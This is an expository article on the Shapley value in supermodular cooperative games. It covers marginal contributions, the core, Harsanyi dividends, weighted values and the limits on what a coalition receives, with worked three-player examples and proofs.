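# The Shapley value in supermodular games: when it equals marginal contributions, and how much any coalition receives

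## What are the Shapley value, a marginal contribution and a supermodular game?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group produces among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. It belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might share the proceeds. The rule gives each member the average of what that member adds to the group, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. In supermodular games, where a member adds more to a larger group, every subgroup receives at least what it could make alone and at most the amount by which the total would fall if the subgroup left.

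When several parties make something together, they must agree on how to divide it. An equal split can break up the partnership. Suppose three partners earn 60 together and two of them could earn 50 without the third. An equal split gives those two 40 between them, so they would do better to leave. A sensible division therefore has to give each group at least what it could make on its own, and most people would also want it to reflect what each party contributes. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, associates the first demand with the core, which serves mainly to predict which divisions will last, and the second with the Shapley value, which serves mainly to recommend a fair one.

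### Worth, contributions and the core

Let N be the set of all n players. A coalition S is any set of players, and its worth v(S) is what its members can make together without the others. The empty coalition has worth 0. A game consists of the players and the worth of every coalition.

Describing each coalition S by a single number v(S) rests on two assumptions, as Shapley (1967) pointed out in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. The first is that v(S), the amount S can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do, is a realistic measure of what S can win. It is too low if the outsiders would badly hurt themselves by carrying out their worst threats. The second is that the players measure their gains on one scale and can transfer them freely to one another, which in practice means that they have money. Shapley thought that many economic situations met both conditions,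 at least approximately.

A small game will serve as the running example. Three players make nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 together make 12, players 1 and 3 make 18, players 2 and 3 make 30, and all three make 60. With v(12) as shorthand for the worth of the coalition of players 1 and 2:

v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0, v(12) = 12, v(13) = 18, v(23) = 30, v(123) = 60.

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the amount i adds by joining, v(S∪i) − v(S), where S∪i means S with i included. Player 1 adds nothing to the empty coalition, 12 to player 2, 18 to player 3, and 30 to the other two together. The 30 is player 1's final marginal contribution, the amount that all the players together would lose if player 1 left. Likewise, the final marginal contribution of a coalition S is v(N) − v(N\S), where N\S is everyone outside S.

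A player's final marginal contribution is the amount the group would lose if that player left. In the example, these contributions are 30, 42 and 48. The players cannot all receive these amounts, which sum to 120, twice what there is to divide. The sum is too large because each player's contribution includes gains that also depend on the other two.

In an additive game, the worth of every coalition is the sum of its members' individual worths, so a player adds the same amount to any coalition and there is no dispute over how to divide the total. In a superadditive game, two coalitions with no common member never lose by merging: v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T). This gives the players a reason to form the full group. Without this condition, as Serrano observes, they might make more in total by splitting into separate coalitions, and v(N) would then be less than they could have had.

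Let x be a division that gives each player i the amount x_i, and let x(S) be the total for the members of S. The core is the set of divisions that satisfy x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, so no coalition can make more by leaving. The economist Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in the 1950s.

Some games have no such division. Strass (2026), in *Cooperative Games*, gives an example with three hospitals in which one hospital alone is worth 0, any two are worth 5, and all three are worth 6. The game is superadditive, so the hospitals do best by staying together. But no pair has a reason to leave only if each of the three pairs receives at least 5. Adding these three requirements counts every hospital twice, so twice the total payment would have to be at least 15. Twice the total is only 12, so every division gives some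 pair a reason to leave.

### Supermodular games

The trouble with the hospitals lies in the order of the gains. The second hospital to join adds 5 and the third adds only 1, so the pairs are strong and the full group has little extra with which to satisfy them. Supermodularity rules this pattern out. A game is supermodular if, for any two coalitions S and T,

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T) + v(S∩T),

where S∪T contains everyone in either coalition and S∩T contains those in both. An equivalent condition is easier to interpret: a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition joined grows. In symbols, whenever T contains S and player i is outside T,

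v(S∪i) − v(S) ≤ v(T∪i) − v(T).

Oyama (2023) proves the equivalence in *Cores of Convex Games*. The coalitions S∪i and T have union T∪i and intersection S, so applying the first condition to them gives v(S∪i) + v(T) ≤ v(T∪i) + v(S), which rearranges to the second condition.

For the other direction, take any S and T, and add the members of S who are not in T one at a time, in the same order, to both S∩T and T. At every step, the coalition that started from T contains the one that started from S∩T, so the new member adds at least as much to it as to the other. Summing these inequalities cancels the intermediate worths and gives v(S) − v(S∩T) ≤ v(S∪T) − v(T), which is the first condition rearranged.

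The running example passes the test, as a table of every marginal contribution makes clear.

| Player | Adds to the empty coalition | Adds to one other player | Adds to both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 to player 2, 18 to player 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 to player 1, 30 to player 3 | 42 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 to player 1, 30 to player 2 | 48 |

The figures never decrease from left to right along a row. The first definition gives the same answer. For example, the worths of coalitions 13 and 23 sum to 48, while the worths of their union and intersection sum to 60 + 0 = 60.

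Supermodular games are also called convex games, an older name that Shapley gave them in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965). Moldovanu and Winter find that term "perhaps misleading" and suggest that "games of increasing returns" would have been more informative.

One of Shapley's models from 1967 illustrates these definitions. A landlord owns a cornfield and does no work, the other players are peasants without land, and k peasants working the field produce a crop worth f(k), with f(0) = 0. A coalition without the landlord produces nothing. A peasant who joins the landlord and k other peasants adds f(k+1) − f(k), so the game is supermodular exactly when each additional peasant adds at least as much to the crop as the one before. If the field becomes crowded and later peasants add less, the game is not supermodular, even though every peasant still adds something.

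Every supermodular game is superadditive. Two coalitions with no common member have an empty intersection, which is worth 0, so the first definition reduces to v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T). The converse is false, as the hospital example shows. A larger coalition can be worth less than a smaller one in a supermodular game, as Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1967) noted in *The Kernel and Bargaining Set for Convex Games*. For example, if each player brings only a fixed cost of 1, every marginal contribution is −1. The game is supermodular because marginal contributions never fall as the coalition grows, but each new player lowers the coalition's worth. This cannot happen when every player is worth 0 alone, as in the running example, because superadditivity then prevents a new player from reducing the total.

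A game is submodular, or concave, if the reverse inequality holds, so that a player's marginal contribution never rises as the coalition grows. Additive games are both supermodular and submodular.

### The Shapley value

A player has a marginal contribution to each coalition they could join, so marginal contributions alone do not determine what each player should be paid. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, and each receives what they add to the worth of those already there. The payments for one order of arrival form a marginal vector. They sum to v(N), because each player receives the increase in worth when they enter. But any single order is arbitrary, and in a supermodular game it favours players who arrive late. The Shapley value φ therefore pays each player the average of their payments over all orders, with every order weighted equally.

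For the running example there are six orders.

| Order of joining | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 12 | 48 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 42 | 18 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 18 | 42 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 15 | 21 | 24 |

The payments are therefore 15, 21 and 24, which sum to 60. In this example, each player receives half of their final marginal contribution. This follows from the dividends below and does not hold in general.

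Listing orders soon becomes impractical, since ten players can arrive in 3,628,800 ways. Many of those orders give the same information about a particular player, however. What player i adds depends on who has already arrived and is unaffected by the sequence in which they came. If the earlier arrivals are the members of S, they could have come in |S|! sequences, where |S| is the number of players in S, and the players still to come can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Grouping the orders in this way gives the weighted formula

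φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S∪i) − v(S) ],

with the sum running over all coalitions S that do not contain i. Strass counts 2^(n−1) terms in this version against n! in the other. For ten players that means 512. With three players the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the other two together, so player 1 receives 0/3 + 12/6 + 18/6 + 30/3 = 15, as before.

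Symmetry sometimes makes the formula unnecessary. In the cornfield game, the landlord is equally likely to arrive in any of the n positions, and a landlord who arrives after k peasants adds f(k). The landlord's share is therefore the average of f(0), f(1), …, f(n−1), and the peasants split the rest of the crop equally.

Shapley did not arrive at the rule by assuming that averages are fair. He set down conditions for a payment rule and proved that exactly one rule meets them all. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives the 1953 axioms in their original form:

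- Efficiency: if only the members of a coalition T affect any worth, so that v(S) = v(S∩T) for every S, then the members of T receive v(T) between them.
- Symmetry: renaming the players renames the payments and changes nothing else.
- Additivity: the payments in the sum of two games are the sums of the payments in each.

Later texts usually split the first axiom into two. One requires the payments to sum to v(N), and the other requires that a player who adds nothing to any coalition receive nothing. Both follow from Shapley's version. The first is the case where T is N. For the second, if player i adds nothing to any coalition, the axiom applies both to N and to N without i. These two coalitions have the same worth, so their members receive the same total and i receives nothing.

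Serrano considers additivity the least persuasive of the axioms as a principle of fairness and describes it as a mathematical convenience. In 1985 Peyton Young replaced both additivity and the rule about players who add nothing with the requirement that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games receive the same payment in both. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this requirement along with symmetry and the requirement that payments sum to v(N). For anyone who doubts additivity, Young's argument for the Shapley value is probably the better one.

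The axioms do not guarantee that a coalition receives at least what it could make on its own. Strass gives a three-player game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains player 1 and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise. The core contains a single division, which gives everything to player 1. The Shapley value gives the players 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so players 1 and 2 together receive 5/6, although they could make 1 without player 3. The game is superadditive but not supermodular, since player 2 adds 1 when joining player 1 alone but nothing when joining players 1 and 3. In a supermodular game, the Shapley value always lies in the core.

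### Dividends

A second way to calculate the Shapley value uses dividends, which attribute each part of the total to the coalition that creates it. A coalition's dividend is the part of its worth that the smaller coalitions inside it do not already produce. A single player's dividend is that player's worth, and a larger coalition's dividend is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. The calculation uses only the subgame on that coalition, which is the game without the other players. John Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1959, and Dehez (2017), in *On Harsanyi dividends and asymmetric values*, traces them to a decomposition that Shapley had already used to prove that his value is unique.

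In the running example, each single player has a dividend of 0, and the three pairs have dividends of 12, 18 and 30. The full group has a dividend of 60 − 12 − 18 − 30 = 0, so all the gains come from pairs.

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of the coalition that creates it. Writing d(S) for the dividend of S,

φ_i = Σ d(S) / |S|, summed over all coalitions S that contain i.

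Player 1 belongs to the pairs with dividends 12 and 18 and receives 6 + 9 = 15. Player 2 receives 6 + 15 = 21, and player 3 receives 9 + 15 = 24. The halves noticed earlier arise because a player who left would take away the whole dividend of each pair they belong to, while the rule credits them with half of it.

Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, derive the equal split from the axioms, which shows why only one rule can satisfy them. In a game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of some fixed group A, and 0 otherwise, players outside A add nothing and receive nothing. The members of A are interchangeable, so they receive equal shares of 1. Multiplying all the worths by a constant, positive or negative, changes only the amount they share. Every game is a sum of such games, one for each possible group A, each multiplied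 by the dividend of A, so additivity determines the payments in the whole game.

A game is supermodular if none of its dividends is negative. The amount player i adds to S is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions made up of i and members of S, including i alone. Enlarging S adds more dividends to this sum, so with no negative dividends the sum cannot fall. *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games* (2026) cites this condition as sufficient, and the running example meets it.

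A supermodular game can have a negative dividend. Another of Strass's games has v(1) = 1, v(2) = 2, v(3) = 3, v(12) = 4, v(13) = 5, v(23) = 6 and v(123) = 8. Each player adds their own worth when joining the empty coalition and one unit more than that when joining any other, so marginal contributions never fall as the coalition grows. Each pair has a dividend of 1, but the dividend of all three players is 8 − (1 + 2 + 3) − (1 + 1 + 1) = −1. The Shapley value still splits every dividend equally among the players in its coalition, including the negative one. Player 1 therefore receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 5/3, which equals the average of their marginal contributions over the six orders.

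## Why does supermodularity guarantee every coalition at least its own worth?

In most orders of joining, some outsiders arrive before the last members of a coalition do. In a supermodular game, these outsiders can raise but never lower what the later members add. The members therefore receive, in total, at least as much as the coalition would have made on its own. Shapley proved this in the 1965 memorandum on convex games and published the proof as a journal article in 1971.

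### Shapley's proof

Suppose the players join in any fixed order, and each receives what they add on arrival. For any coalition S, let i_1, i_2, …, i_m be its members in order of arrival.

When i_k arrives, the earlier members of S are already there, perhaps along with some outsiders. A player adds at least as much to a larger group, so i_k receives at least

v(i_1…i_k) − v(i_1…i_(k−1)),

which is what i_k would have added if the outsiders had stayed away. Summing over all the members of S gives

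x(S) ≥ [v(i_1) − 0] + [v(i_1 i_2) − v(i_1)] + … + [v(S) − v(i_1…i_(m−1))] = v(S).

Each intermediate worth appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except v(S). The argument works for every coalition, and the payments sum to v(N), so the marginal vector lies in the core.

The Shapley value is the average of the marginal vectors over all n! orders. If S receives at least v(S) in every order, it receives at least v(S) on average, so φ(S) ≥ v(S).

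For the running example, the table compares each coalition's worth with its payment in the order 1, 3, 2 and under the Shapley value.

| Coalition | Worth | Payment in the order 1, 3, 2 | Payment under the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 42 | 21 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 24 |
| 12 | 12 | 42 | 36 |
| 13 | 18 | 18 | 39 |
| 23 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 123 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the order 1, 3, 2, players 1 and 3 arrive before player 2 and together receive the 18 they could make without player 2. In the order 1, 2, 3, player 2 arrives between them, so player 3 adds 48 instead of 18, and the pair receives 48.

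The hospital game shows how the proof fails without supermodularity. If the hospitals join in the order 1, 2, 3, they receive 0, 5 and 1. Hospital 3 would have added 5 to hospital 1 alone but adds only 1 after hospital 2 has joined. Hospitals 1 and 3 therefore receive 1 between them, although they could make 5 by themselves.

The core is arguably too strict a standard, because it rejects a division whenever some coalition could gain by leaving, even if an outsider could then win over one of the coalition's members with a better offer. The bargaining set is more lenient and disregards objections that another player can answer this way. In the hospital game, an equal division gives each hospital 2. Hospital 1 can object to hospital 3 by proposing a pair with hospital 2. But hospital 1 gains only if it offers hospital 2 less than 3 of the pair's 5, and hospital 3 can match that offer and still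 keep more than 2. By symmetry, every objection can be answered this way, so the equal division belongs to the bargaining set even though the core is empty.

Maschler and colleagues proved that in a supermodular game the bargaining set and the core are the same. If a division gives every player at least what they could make alone but gives some larger coalition less than its worth, some player has an objection that its target cannot answer. The bargaining set, though a more lenient standard than the core, therefore also guarantees every coalition at least its worth.

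### The corners of the core

In the running example, every division of the 60 corresponds to a point in a plane, because any two payments determine the third. The core is a hexagon in this plane, and its corners are the six marginal vectors. Shapley proved that the corners of the core of any supermodular game are exactly its marginal vectors, where a corner is a core division that does not lie midway between two other core divisions. Oyama gives a proof in two parts.

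The first part shows that every marginal vector is a corner of the core. Let x be the marginal vector for some order of arrival, and number the players in that order. For every k, x gives the first k players exactly their worth in total. Suppose x lay midway between two core divisions y and z. Both would give the first k players at least their worth, and the two amounts would average to exactly that worth, so both amounts would equal it. The case k = 1 then fixes player 1's payment, k = 2 fixes player 2's, and so on, so y and z would both equal x.

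The second part shows that there are no other corners. Call a coalition tight if it receives exactly its worth. In a supermodular game, if S and T are tight under a core division x, then so are their union and intersection. The payments satisfy

x(S∪T) + x(S∩T) = x(S) + x(T) = v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S∪T) + v(S∩T).

Because x is in the core, x(S∪T) and x(S∩T) are each at least the worth of the corresponding coalition. Their sum is at most the sum of the two worths, so each equals the worth of its coalition.

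Now let x be any corner, and consider a longest chain of tight coalitions that grows at every step from the empty coalition to N. If every step adds one player, each player receives what they add to those before them, so x is a marginal vector.

Suppose instead that one step, from A to B, adds at least two players, i and j. Some tight coalition must contain exactly one of them. Otherwise, moving a small amount from i to j, or the same amount from j to i, would not change any tight coalition's total. Every other coalition receives more than its worth, so it would still receive at least its worth if the amount were small enough. Both transfers would then produce core divisions with x midway between them, so x would not be a corner.

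So let C be a tight coalition that contains i but not j. The coalition (A∪C)∩B is tight, because unions and intersections of tight coalitions are tight. It contains A and i but not j, so it lies strictly between A and B and could be added to the chain, which contradicts the assumption that the chain is as long as possible. Every step therefore adds a single player.

Maschler and colleagues call a non-empty core "regular" if it has the property used here, that the union and intersection of any two tight coalitions are always tight. They report that the 1965 memorandum showed that a game has a regular core exactly when it is supermodular.

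The first part of the proof also implies that every supermodular game is exact, meaning that for each coalition S, some core division gives S exactly v(S). Any order in which the members of S arrive before everyone else produces such a division. But Madiman (2008) notes in *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory*, citing a counterexample by Rabie, that exactness is not enough to put the Shapley value in the core. Shapley's argument needs all the marginal vectors to be in the core, and exactness does not ensure that.

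### The centre of gravity

Shapley described the value of a convex game as the centre of gravity of the corners of its core, which is correct if each corner is weighted by the number of orders that lead to it. In the running example, the six orders lead to six different corners, so the weights are equal. In other games, several orders can lead to the same corner.

Suppose players 1 and 2 make 6 together, all three players make 12, and every other coalition makes nothing. The pair and the full group each have a dividend of 6, and no dividend is negative, so the game is supermodular. Its core has four corners. The table gives the payments to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

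| Corner | Orders that lead to it | External angle |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 12, 0) | 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2 | 120° |
| (12, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1 | 120° |
| (0, 6, 6) | 1, 2, 3 | 60° |
| (6, 0, 6) | 2, 1, 3 | 60° |

Averaging the corners with the first two counted twice gives the Shapley value, (5, 5, 2). Counting each corner once would give (4.5, 4.5, 3), and the centroid of the core is about (4.67, 4.67, 2.67). Dehez warns against confusing the Shapley value with either of these other points. The Shapley value is guaranteed to equal the average of the corners, each counted once, only when all the marginal vectors are different.

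The extra weight on some corners reflects the shape of the core. The external angle at a corner of a flat figure is the angle a person walking around its edge would turn there. In the example, the corners that two orders share have external angles twice as large as the others. Pechersky (2015), in *A note on external angles of the core of convex TU games*, proved that in any supermodular game, the external angle at a corner of the core is proportional to the number of marginal vectors that coincide there. With more than three players, the core can have more than two dimensions, and a corresponding measure replaces the flat angle.

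*The Shapley value of TU games, differences of the cores of convex games* (Pechersky, 2012) shows that the Shapley value of a supermodular game is the Steiner point of its core, which is the average of the core's corners weighted by their external angles. One can therefore find the Shapley value from the core's shape and position alone, without knowing which orders lead to which corner.

### If every marginal vector is in the core

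Ichiishi (1981), in *Super-modularity*, first proved the converse of Shapley's theorem, that a game is supermodular if every marginal vector lies in the core. A short proof compares two neighbours in an order of arrival.

Take any coalition S and two players i and j outside it. Choose an order in which the members of S arrive first, followed by i, then j, then everyone else. The members of S receive v(S) between them, and j receives v(S∪i∪j) − v(S∪i). By assumption this marginal vector is in the core, so the coalition S∪j must receive at least its worth:

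v(S) + v(S∪i∪j) − v(S∪i) ≥ v(S∪j).

Rearranging gives

v(S∪i∪j) − v(S∪i) ≥ v(S∪j) − v(S),

so player j adds at least as much after i has joined as before. This is true for every choice of S, i and j. Any larger coalition T that contains S but not j can be reached from S by adding one player at a time, and j's contribution does not fall at any step. The game is therefore supermodular.

Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026), in *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games*, describe the same comparison in terms of a queue. If a player would add more by moving one place forward, the marginal vector for the original order cannot be in the core. Kuipers, Vermeulen and Voorneveld (2010), in *A generalization of the Shapley-Ichiishi result*, derive the converse differently, by grouping games whose cores have the same structure and showing that a system of linear inequalities defines each group.

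The proof also shows that we don't need to check every order. Each order tests one inequality for each pair of neighbours, and the inequality stays the same if the two neighbours swap places. With three players there are six inequalities, and each order tests two of them. The orders 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2 cover all six. If the marginal vectors of these three orders are in the core, so are the other three.

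With ten players there are 11,520 inequalities and 3,628,800 orders. Each order tests nine inequalities, so many orders test the same ones. According to *Convexity and Marginal Vectors* (2002), the share of marginal vectors needed to establish supermodularity tends to zero as the number of players grows.

### The Shapley value can be in the core of other games

By Ichiishi's theorem, a game is supermodular if every marginal vector is in the core. The theorem does not imply that a game is supermodular whenever its Shapley value is in the core. The Shapley value is the average of the marginal vectors, and an average can satisfy a condition that some of the vectors violate.

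*A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) gives a family of games in which the core can be non-empty without containing the Shapley value, and can contain it without the game being supermodular. Players 1, 2 and 3 make 25, 15 and 20 alone. Players 1 and 2 make 40 together, players 1 and 3 make 69, and players 2 and 3 make 66. The worth of the full group, z, varies across the family. The core is non-empty once z reaches 91, the Shapley value is in the core once z reaches 97, and the game is supermodular only once z reaches 115.

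At z = 100, for example, the order 3, 1, 2 gives 20 to player 3, 49 to player 1 and 31 to player 2. Players 2 and 3 receive 51 together, less than the 66 they could make on their own, so this marginal vector is outside the core. The Shapley value, (32, 25.5, 42.5), gives the same pair 68 and every other coalition at least its own worth.

Dehez and Pacini also calculated how common such games are among superadditive three-player games with a non-empty core. They rescaled each game so that single players are worth 0 and the full group is worth 1, and treated all possible pair worths as equally likely. The Shapley value lies in the core of 64% of these games, but only 30% are supermodular. These percentages depend on the equal-likelihood assumption and apply only to three players. Still, supermodularity is clearly far from necessary for the Shapley value to lie in the core, and several weaker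 conditions are known to be sufficient.

The Shapley value can fall outside the core even when some marginal vectors are in it. Bando and colleagues describe a game in which players 1 and 2 lose 3 if they work together without player 3, all three together make 1, and every other coalition makes 0. Four of the six orders give the whole 1 to either player 1 or player 2, and these divisions are in the core. In the other two orders, players 1 and 2 arrive first, the second of them receives −3, and player 3 receives 4. Because of these two orders, the average over all six, which is the Shapley value, is (−1/6, −1/6, 4/3). This is outside the core because players 1 and 2 would each do better alone.

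### The core and the marginal vectors in any game

The hull of the marginal vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Each point in the hull gives the players' expected payments when a lottery chooses the order in which they join. The Shapley value is the point given by the lottery in which every order is equally likely. Game theorists call the hull the Weber set, after Robert Weber.

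In a supermodular game, the core equals the hull of the marginal vectors. The core contains every marginal vector and therefore all their weighted averages, which make up the hull. The core is also a bounded set with flat sides, so each of its points is a weighted average of its corners, and the corners are the marginal vectors. Ichiishi proved the converse, that a game is supermodular if its core equals this hull.

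In games that are not supermodular, only one of the two inclusions still holds. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, proved that the hull contains the core in every game. Proofs normally used induction on the number of players until *A short proof of the inclusion of the core in the Weber set* (1992) used a standard result of convex analysis instead. A proof of this kind can use the separation theorem, by which a flat boundary can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it.

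Suppose that some core division x were outside the hull. By the separation theorem, there would be numbers y_1, …, y_n such that Σ y_i m_i > Σ y_i x_i for every marginal vector m. Number the players so that y_1 ≥ y_2 ≥ … ≥ y_n, and let m be the marginal vector for the order 1, 2, …, n. The weighted sum for x can be rewritten as

Σ y_i x_i = (y_1 − y_2) x(1) + (y_2 − y_3) x(12) + … + (y_(n−1) − y_n) x(1…n−1) + y_n x(N),

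and the same formula applies to m. None of the differences in brackets is negative. Under m, the first k players receive exactly their worth, and under x they receive at least that much. The totals for N are equal. So Σ y_i m_i cannot be greater than Σ y_i x_i, which contradicts the choice of the numbers.

The hull can be much larger than the core. In Strass's game where player 1 needs a partner to make 1, the core is the single division (1, 0, 0). Four orders give this division, one gives (0, 1, 0) and one gives (0, 0, 1), so the hull is the whole triangle of ways to divide 1 without a negative payment. The Shapley value is in the triangle but outside the core. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026), which applies these ideas to groups that insure one another, uses the hull as an outer bound because the hull always contains both the Shapley value and the core.

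The rewritten sum also gives a quick way to find the core division of a supermodular game that maximises a weighted sum of the payments. The players join in increasing order of weight, so that those with the largest weights join last, when they add the most. In the running example, weights of 1, 2 and 3 give the order 1, 2, 3 and payments of (0, 12, 48). The weighted sum is 24 + 144 = 168, the highest at any corner. Madiman traces this "greedy" method to Jack Edmonds, who developed it for polymatroids, a closely related class of geometric objects. Edmonds and Shapley worked out their theories at about the same time in the mid-1960s, and each knew of the other's work.

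### Weighted Shapley values

The Shapley value gives the same amount to players with identical contributions. In 1953, Shapley also considered a version that allows for differences between players that are not reflected in the worths, such as bargaining ability. Each player i has a positive weight w_i, and the members of a coalition split its dividend in proportion to their weights instead of equally.

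With weights of 1, 2 and 3 in the running example, player 1 receives a third of the 12 from the pair {1, 2} and a quarter of the 18 from the pair {1, 3}, for a total of 8.5. Player 2 receives 8 + 12 = 20, and player 3 receives 13.5 + 18 = 31.5. Every coalition still receives at least its worth. For instance, players 2 and 3 together receive 51.5 and could make 30 without player 1.

This happens because a weighted value is also an average over orders. Dehez describes the lottery that picks the order. It first draws the player who joins last, then the next-to-last from those who remain, and so on back to the first, each time with probabilities proportional to the weights. If players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 3, player 3 comes last with probability 3/6, and player 2 then comes second with probability 2/3, so the order 1, 2, 3 has probability 1/3. Since every order gives a core division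 in a supermodular game, every weighted value is in the core.

Dov Monderer, Dov Samet and Shapley proved in 1992 that the weighted values cover the core of every game, provided that they include the limits reached as some weights shrink to zero relative to others. They called this "somewhat surprising", since the core is based on the threat to leave and weighted values are based on a rule for sharing gains. In a supermodular game the two sets are identical, so any core division can be justified as a weighted Shapley value for suitable weights. In the running example, the payments approach the corner (0, 12, 48) as player 2's weight grows without limit relative to player 1's, and player 3's grows without limit relative to player 2's.

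So stability alone is no reason to prefer equal weights. The argument for choosing the ordinary Shapley value over other points in the core has to rely on the symmetry axiom.

Supermodularity also ensures that raising a player's weight never reduces that player's payment, because a larger weight makes the player likely to join later, when the player's contribution is at least as large. In other games it can reduce the payment, as it does in Strass's game. Player 2 receives 1/6 there if all the weights are 1, but 3/20 if player 2's weight is raised to 3, because player 2 then tends to arrive after both of the others, when player 2 adds nothing. Dehez credits Guillermo Owen with discovering this effect in 1968, and Monderer, Samet and Shapley with proving that supermodular games are the only ones in which it never occurs.

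Other ways of splitting the dividends can leave a coalition with less than its worth. If no coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend, any split that gives every member a non-negative share of each dividend produces a core division. The members of S then receive all the dividends created within S, which add up to v(S), and their shares of other dividends cannot reduce that total. If a supermodular game has a negative dividend, some splits fall outside the core. In Strass's other game, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 3 alone, and the full group has a dividend of −1. Assigning the whole −1 to player 1 and the dividends of the pairs to the other players would leave player 1 with 0, although player 1 can make 1 alone.

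## What is the most a coalition can receive, and where between the limits does its payment fall?

In a supermodular game, every coalition receives at least its own worth, and this also limits how much any coalition can receive. The players outside S form a coalition too, so they receive at least v(N\S). Since the payments sum to v(N), at most v(N) − v(N\S) remains for S:

v(S) ≤ φ(S) ≤ v(N) − v(N\S).

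The upper limit on S's payment is its final marginal contribution. *Axiomatization of the core of positive games* (Dehez, 2024) gives these two limits for a single player in any core division. They also hold for coalitions, because the argument requires only that the division be in the core.

The same limit applies in each order of joining. Members of S add the most when all the outsiders have already joined, and they then add v(N) − v(N\S) in total. The Shapley payment to S is the average of its members' total contribution over all orders, so it cannot exceed this amount.

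In the running example, the limits are as follows.

| Coalition | Lower limit | Shapley payment | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 21 | 42 |
| 3 | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| 12 | 12 | 36 | 60 |
| 13 | 18 | 39 | 60 |
| 23 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 123 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The distance between the limits is v(N) − v(S) − v(N\S), which is what S and the outsiders gain by working together, so it is the same for S and N\S. Player 1 and the pair {2, 3} make 0 and 30 separately and 60 together, a gain of 30. Player 1 receives part of the gain and the pair receives the rest. Here each side receives 15 of the gain.

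The distance between a coalition's payment and its lower limit also shows how far the players could move from the Shapley value towards another division before that coalition would do better to leave. Suppose that, of the three partners who earn 60 together, players 1 and 2 can earn 50 without player 3, and every other coalition earns nothing. The Shapley value gives the pair about 56.7, and an equal split gives it 40. A weighted average of the two divisions gives the pair at least 50 only if the Shapley value has a weight of at least 0.6. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026) derives thresholds of this kind for each coalition. In a supermodular game no threshold exceeds 1, because the Shapley value gives every coalition at least what it could earn alone.

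### Why the players cannot all receive their final marginal contributions

In the running example, paying each player what the group would lose without them requires 120, which is twice what there is to divide.

The same problem arises in every supermodular game that is not additive. In any order of joining, each player adds at most their final marginal contribution, and the amounts they add sum to v(N). The final marginal contributions therefore sum to at least v(N). If they sum to exactly v(N), every player adds their final marginal contribution in every order, so each player adds the same amount to every coalition they join, and the game is additive.

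*Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games* (Andreescu and Šunić, 2007) gives a four-player example. Players 1, 2 and 3 make 4 together, any other three players make 3, and all four make 6. The players' final marginal contributions are 3, 3, 3 and 2, which total 11. In an extreme case from lecture slides by Tefagh, the full group of n players makes 1 and every smaller coalition makes nothing. Each player's final marginal contribution is then 1, so paying every player that amount would take n times what the group makes.

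*Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (Skoda and Venel, 2023) gives a version of the Shapley value that illustrates the difficulty. All the players start in a room and leave one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which their departure reduces the worth of the group. If player 3 leaves the running example first, player 3 receives 48, and 12 remains for the other two. If player 2 leaves next, player 2 receives all 12 and player 1 receives nothing. The first player to leave always receives their final marginal contribution, but later players may receive less than theirs because they leave a smaller group.

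One could instead scale the contributions down to fit the total. The τ-value, which Stef Tijs introduced in 1981, does this in supermodular games. It pays each player their own worth plus the same fraction of the gap between that worth and their final marginal contribution. In the four-player example the fraction is 6/11, so the first three players receive about 1.64 each and player 4 receives about 1.09. Under the Shapley value, the first three receive about 1.67 each and player 4 receives 1.

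The τ-value keeps each individual player within the limits, but it can give a coalition of two or more players less than its worth. In a game that Czarnecki and colleagues use for another purpose, players 1, 2 and 3 together make 2, players 4 and 5 together make 1, and there are no other gains. The final marginal contributions are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 8. The total to divide is 3, so the τ-value pays each player 3/8 of their final marginal contribution. Players 4 and 5 receive 3/4 between them, although together they could make 1 without the others. The Shapley value gives them 1/2 each.

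### Using dividends to locate the payment

Both limits and the payment are sums of dividends, so comparing them dividend by dividend shows where the payment falls. Under the equal split, the members of S receive the fraction |S∩T|/|T| of each coalition T's dividend:

φ(S) = Σ d(T) × |S∩T| / |T|, summed over all coalitions T.

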